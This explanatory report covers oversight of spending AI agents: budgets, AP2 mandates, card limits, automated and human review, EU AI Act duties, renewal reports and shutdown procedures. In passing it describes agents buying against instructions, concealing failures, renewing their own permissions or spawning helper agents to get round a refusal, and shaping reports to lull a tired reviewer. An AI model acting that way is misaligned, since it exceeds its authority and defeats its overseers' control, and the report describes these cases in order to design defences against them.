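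Suppose the retailer's price tracker runs every hour, and each run normally costs $1.25 and has a budget of $2.50. If a loop raises spending to a rate of $300 a day, the run halts after 12 minutes, whereas a prepaid balance would have let the loop continue for 17 hours. But the halt applies only to that run. If the schedule starts a new run every hour and each one gets stuck, the agent will spend $60 a day until somebody notices. The retailer therefore also needs a rule that stops the schedule after repeated halts.

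Switching to a cheaper model near the limit is sensible for an agent that only writes reports, but riskier for one that places orders, because a weaker model takes over just when something has gone wrong.

A run budget also misses any spending that bypasses it, as a second key did in the Codex case. *Your Agent Needs an Allowance*, by a developer writing as shyanming, describes a near miss of this kind during work on spending limits for a business that runs AI systems for clients. The design documents placed the check in a function that covered seven of the software's spending routes, but about forty others went through a different function. The tests would have passed even with those routes unchecked.

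### Spending mandates and card controls

Run budgets deal with model costs. For purchases from outside sellers, the most fully specified form of spending mandate is AP2.

When the user is present, the agent assembles a basket, the seller signs it, and the user sees the exact basket and approves it. When the user is away, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts a mandate that sets limits on a future purchase.
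2. The user reads and signs it on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.
3. The agent finds something to buy and signs a second mandate for that exact purchase.
4. The seller checks the basket against the user's limits, and the payment companies check the payment.
5. Each side issues a signed receipt, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

Ordinary code has to make all these checks, because the protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. According to Eco, the limits can cover the total budget, approved sellers, price and date ranges, and how often the agent may buy. The retailer could sign a mandate for data sets from three named sellers, at up to $40 each and $100 in total, until Friday, which would be far more informative than a $210 top-up with no instructions.

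Card companies offer simpler versions. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that the payment processor FIS recommends virtual cards made for a single agent, with a spending limit, a list of approved sellers and an expiry date. In October 2026, Walmart announced a feature that lets customers cap an agent's spending or approve its purchases.

A spending limit alone misses many unauthorized purchases. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. An agent that accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier stays within the card limit but exceeds its authority. A list of approved sellers would catch this.

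A sequence of individually harmless payments is harder to catch. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that the agent wallets announced by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, limit each payment but not the series. Suppose an agent buys a $9 list of email addresses, a $5 web address and a $12 mailing subscription. Each purchase is small and legal, but together they equip a spam campaign. An AP2 budget or a daily cap would limit total spending to, say, $100, but it would not restrict what the purchases are used for, and these three total only $26.

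A permission can also stay valid after the instruction behind it no longer applies. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop had received a valid access token, which the user might have approved weeks earlier for a different task, and only the agent's provider knew about the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes tying each permission to one task and checking it before each action. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require many such agents to keep records of their actions, but it doesn't expressly require companies to link those records into one chain.

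AP2 has weaknesses of its own. The agent drafts the mandate, so a user who signs without reading lets the agent set its own limits. The protocol also requires an agent to have a receipt showing that the previous mandate failed before it presents another. This should stop an agent using one permission for several purchases at once, but it relies on the agent, which AP2 is designed not to trust. If two sellers each see a full $100 budget, that is another form of Microsoft's bug, so someone other than the agent has to track the total spent. These details may change, since the AP2 groups at FIDO, an industry body best known for sign-in standards, are still working on the standard.

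### Automated review, with people for large decisions

Neither budgets nor mandates would stop an agent from deleting the customer records. For that, something has to examine the action before it happens.

Nobody can review every action by hand. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the people did. It makes sense for software to review routine actions and send a person only the few that are large, unusual or impossible to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the operator specify in advance what the agent may do without approval, that software verify anything that doesn't need judgement, and that related actions go to the reviewer as a batch.

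The retailer could use fixed rules for the worst cases, such as forbidding agents to delete backups and holding any deletion of more than ten customer records until the manager approves it. Fixed rules are easier to trust than a model's review, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a second model could review the remaining actions. If it ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and reread everything the price tracker reads in a day, the extra input would cost about 35 cents. But a small model may miss a subtle problem, and text that deceives the agent may deceive the reviewing model too.

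The threshold should depend on what an action could do as well as its price. Otherwise an order for $600 of stock would wait for approval while a free command to wipe the database went through.

If the manager doesn't respond, the agent doesn't take the action but carries on with everything else. This design doesn't stop the whole agent by default, so an abandoned agent could run for years, taking only actions that the software classifies as routine.

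The design also leaves people with the rare, difficult decisions that, as Bainbridge argued, automation prepares them for least. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include having people regularly do the task without AI and moving them between assisted and unassisted work. The retailer's manager might compare suppliers' prices by hand one morning a month. Few businesses will want to pay for this work, since they bought the agent to avoid it.

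### What EU law will require

All five designs eventually depend on a human reviewer. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for such reviewers only in high-risk systems, like those used in hiring or credit scoring. A price tracker for a small shop is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. People must be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

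The article doesn't require reviews at fixed intervals or permissions that expire. An operator could use expiring permissions to help meet the duty, but would still have to show that the reviewer can monitor the system while it runs.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, starts them on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Operators often replace the model behind an agent, so how many agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

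The Act also requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for dividing responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since training and instructions didn't prevent the bias in the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

### What a renewal report should contain

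A better remedy is to give the reviewer something worth reading. For the retailer's agent, a report that a person could get through in 20 minutes might contain:

- every irreversible or unusual action, such as deletions, changes to access and first orders from a new supplier
- the number and value of orders by supplier, next to the previous period's figures
- 20 entries picked at random from the raw log
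- actions that the automated checks blocked or sent to a person
- complaints and corrections from staff, suppliers and customers
- any new credential, wallet, account or helper agent
- unfinished commitments, and what it would cost to stop today
- the limits the agent would have in the next period, with any changes marked

The random sample can catch common faults, while the full list of irreversible actions is needed for rare but disastrous ones. If a fault affects a share *f* of the entries, a sample of *n* finds at least one bad entry with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When 5% of entries are bad, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including one. When one entry in a thousand is a disastrous deletion, the chance is only 2%, so the report has to list every deletion.

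The report should come from the supplier's confirmations, the database's log and the provider's bill rather than from the agent, because agents sometimes conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw logs. Fireblocks gives similar advice about payments, which an operator can check by comparing the signed payments with the transfers on the public ledger.

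The report should also include the reviewer's decision. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, notes that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It would rather see a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the events that trigger an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The retailer would be wise to do the same, so that a reviewer who finds a fault can check when it started.

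To keep reviews careful, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. For example, the manager might note how many orders the shop should have needed that week before checking how many the agent placed. They also suggest recording how long reviews take. If review time falls from 20 minutes to three and the reviewer still approves every renewal, the reviewer has probably stopped reading.

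Planted errors are the most useful of these methods because they measure *p*, the number the schedule depends on. If the retailer plants one false order a month and the manager catches 6 of the 12 in a year, the best estimate of *p* is 50%. With only 12 planted orders, the range is still about 21% to 79%, so a company with many agents should pool results across them. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it in performance reviews.

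### Different people for reviewing and paying

The person who pays decides whether the agent is worth $210 a week, while the reviewer judges whether it behaved properly. A shop manager who needs tomorrow's prices will be tempted to assume that an agent worth the money has also behaved properly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should approve it. They also want companies to drop productivity targets that penalise careful reviewing.

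Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. A finance clerk would lack the competence, and few people have all four without also having a stake in the result. In a larger company, the manager of a similar team could review the agent. In a shop, the owner could review an agent that the manager uses. Someone who works alone can at least separate the review from the payment, for example by reviewing on Thursday and paying on Monday.

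Businesses already accept this sort of friction when making payments. PYMNTS reports that 57% of the chief financial officers in one survey require two approvals or a confirmation call for outgoing payments. But a second approval can add less protection than it seems to. Two people who each independently catch half of all faults will together catch 75%, but if the second signs whatever the first has signed, they still catch only 50% and take up two people's time. Asking each person a different question and letting either refuse should help keep their checks independent.

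A reviewer with no stake can also be too strict, since they lose nothing by refusing. The manager who relies on the agent should be able to appeal to someone senior and include the report with the appeal.

### Keeping renewal out of the agent's reach

None of these checkpoints works if the agent can renew its own permission, and ordinary access may be enough to let it. An agent that can read the manager's email can open the renewal link, and one that uses the manager's browser may already be signed in to the renewal page.

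The existing systems put their controls outside the agent. Microsoft keeps language models out of TokenOps's enforcement because the agent being governed shouldn't decide whether to stop. AP2 requires a human signature or a trusted provider's authority behind every mandate. Fireblocks's software for agents contains no spending cap, so every limit sits outside the agent. The company advises requiring two approvers for any change to those limits.

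For the retailer, this means approving renewals on a separate device, from an account the agent has never used. The agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to create other credentials or edit the record of its expiry date. Any helper agents it starts should share its permission and expire with it. If each new agent got its own 30 days, an agent could get around a refused renewal by starting another agent on day 29.

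An agent can also influence the reviewer without touching the button. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident and easier to skim as its overseer tires. That would be hard for a shop to do, but building the report from sources other than the agent removes most of the agent's opportunity to influence the reviewer.

### Winding down after a refusal

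Reviewers will hesitate to refuse if nobody knows what happens after a refusal. An agent that simply loses its access may leave orders half-placed, servers still rented and customers waiting for a report.

shyanming's system cancels queued jobs, pauses recurring ones and lets work in progress finish, because an interrupted job wastes the money already spent and can leave things broken. That is the right approach when an agent has reached a budget or its permission has lapsed because the reviewer was ill. It could be the wrong one when the reviewer has found misconduct, since letting the agent finish would complete the harm. A refusal should therefore state which kind it is.

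After an ordinary refusal, the retailer could proceed in this order:

1. Block new jobs and purchases, and let current ones finish within an hour.
2. Have a person or a plain script shut down rented servers and cancel subscriptions, working from a list kept outside the agent.
3. Cancel the agent's credentials.
4. Tell the staff who rely on the agent, and any supplier with an open order, why it stopped and whether it will return.
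5. Save the logs.

After a finding of misconduct, the agent's credentials should be revoked first. The script matters in both cases because an agent with no access or no credit can't clean up after itself. The operator also needs a cash reserve. If subscribers pay a month in advance for $45 a day of reports, the retailer would owe them about $675 in refunds if it closed on an average day, so the operator shouldn't treat all the earnings as profit when sweeping them.

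Resuming an account also needs care, because an agent might restart a job that somebody deliberately stopped a month earlier. When shyanming's system pauses an account, it therefore records exactly what it switched off, and later restores only that. The first two times a customer reaches the spending limit, the account resumes automatically at the next billing period. After three times in three months, a person has to review it first. These ideas are sensible but little tested, since shyanming, who sells the service, had launched it only a week before describing it.

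The retailer could practise by refusing a renewal once or twice a year. After managing for two days without its agent, it will find refusing easier when it matters.

### A schedule for 50 agents

A company with 50 agents needs a lot of staff time to give them all the same attention. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing every agent weekly takes 16.7 hours a week. If the company reviews the five riskiest weekly and the other 45 monthly, it needs about 5.1 hours a week.

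| Schedule | Reviews a week | Hours a week | Cost at $40 an hour | Longest gap between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 weekly | 50 | 16.7 | $667 | 7 days |
| Five weekly, 45 monthly | About 15 | 5.1 | $205 | 7 days for five agents, a month for 45 |

The second schedule saves about 600 hours a year, worth $24,000. It may also improve the reviews, because a reviewer who reads three reports a day is less likely to skim than one who reads ten.

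However, faults in the 45 agents last longer. If a review has a 50% chance of catching a fault, the average time to catch one rises from 10.5 days to about 46. If one in ten of these agents develops a lasting fault each year, the 4.5 faults would each run about 35 days longer, adding 158 days of faulty operation. The $24,000 saving works out to about $150 for each of those days, so it is worthwhile only if a faulty agent in this group does less than $150 of harm a day, including harm to people outside the company.

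That calculation assumes the company picked the right five agents. It should rank agents by what they can access and whether the damage they could do is reversible, because running cost is a poor guide to both. New agents should stay in the weekly group until they have a track record, and an agent should return to it after it has a fault, switches to a new model or gains wider access.

The company could use one of the 11.5 hours it saves each week for surprise reviews of three agents chosen at random from the 45. Each agent would get an extra review about every 15 weeks. These reviews would give the company some idea of whether its ranking was wrong before an agent in the monthly group did something expensive, though they would barely reduce how long a typical fault lasts.
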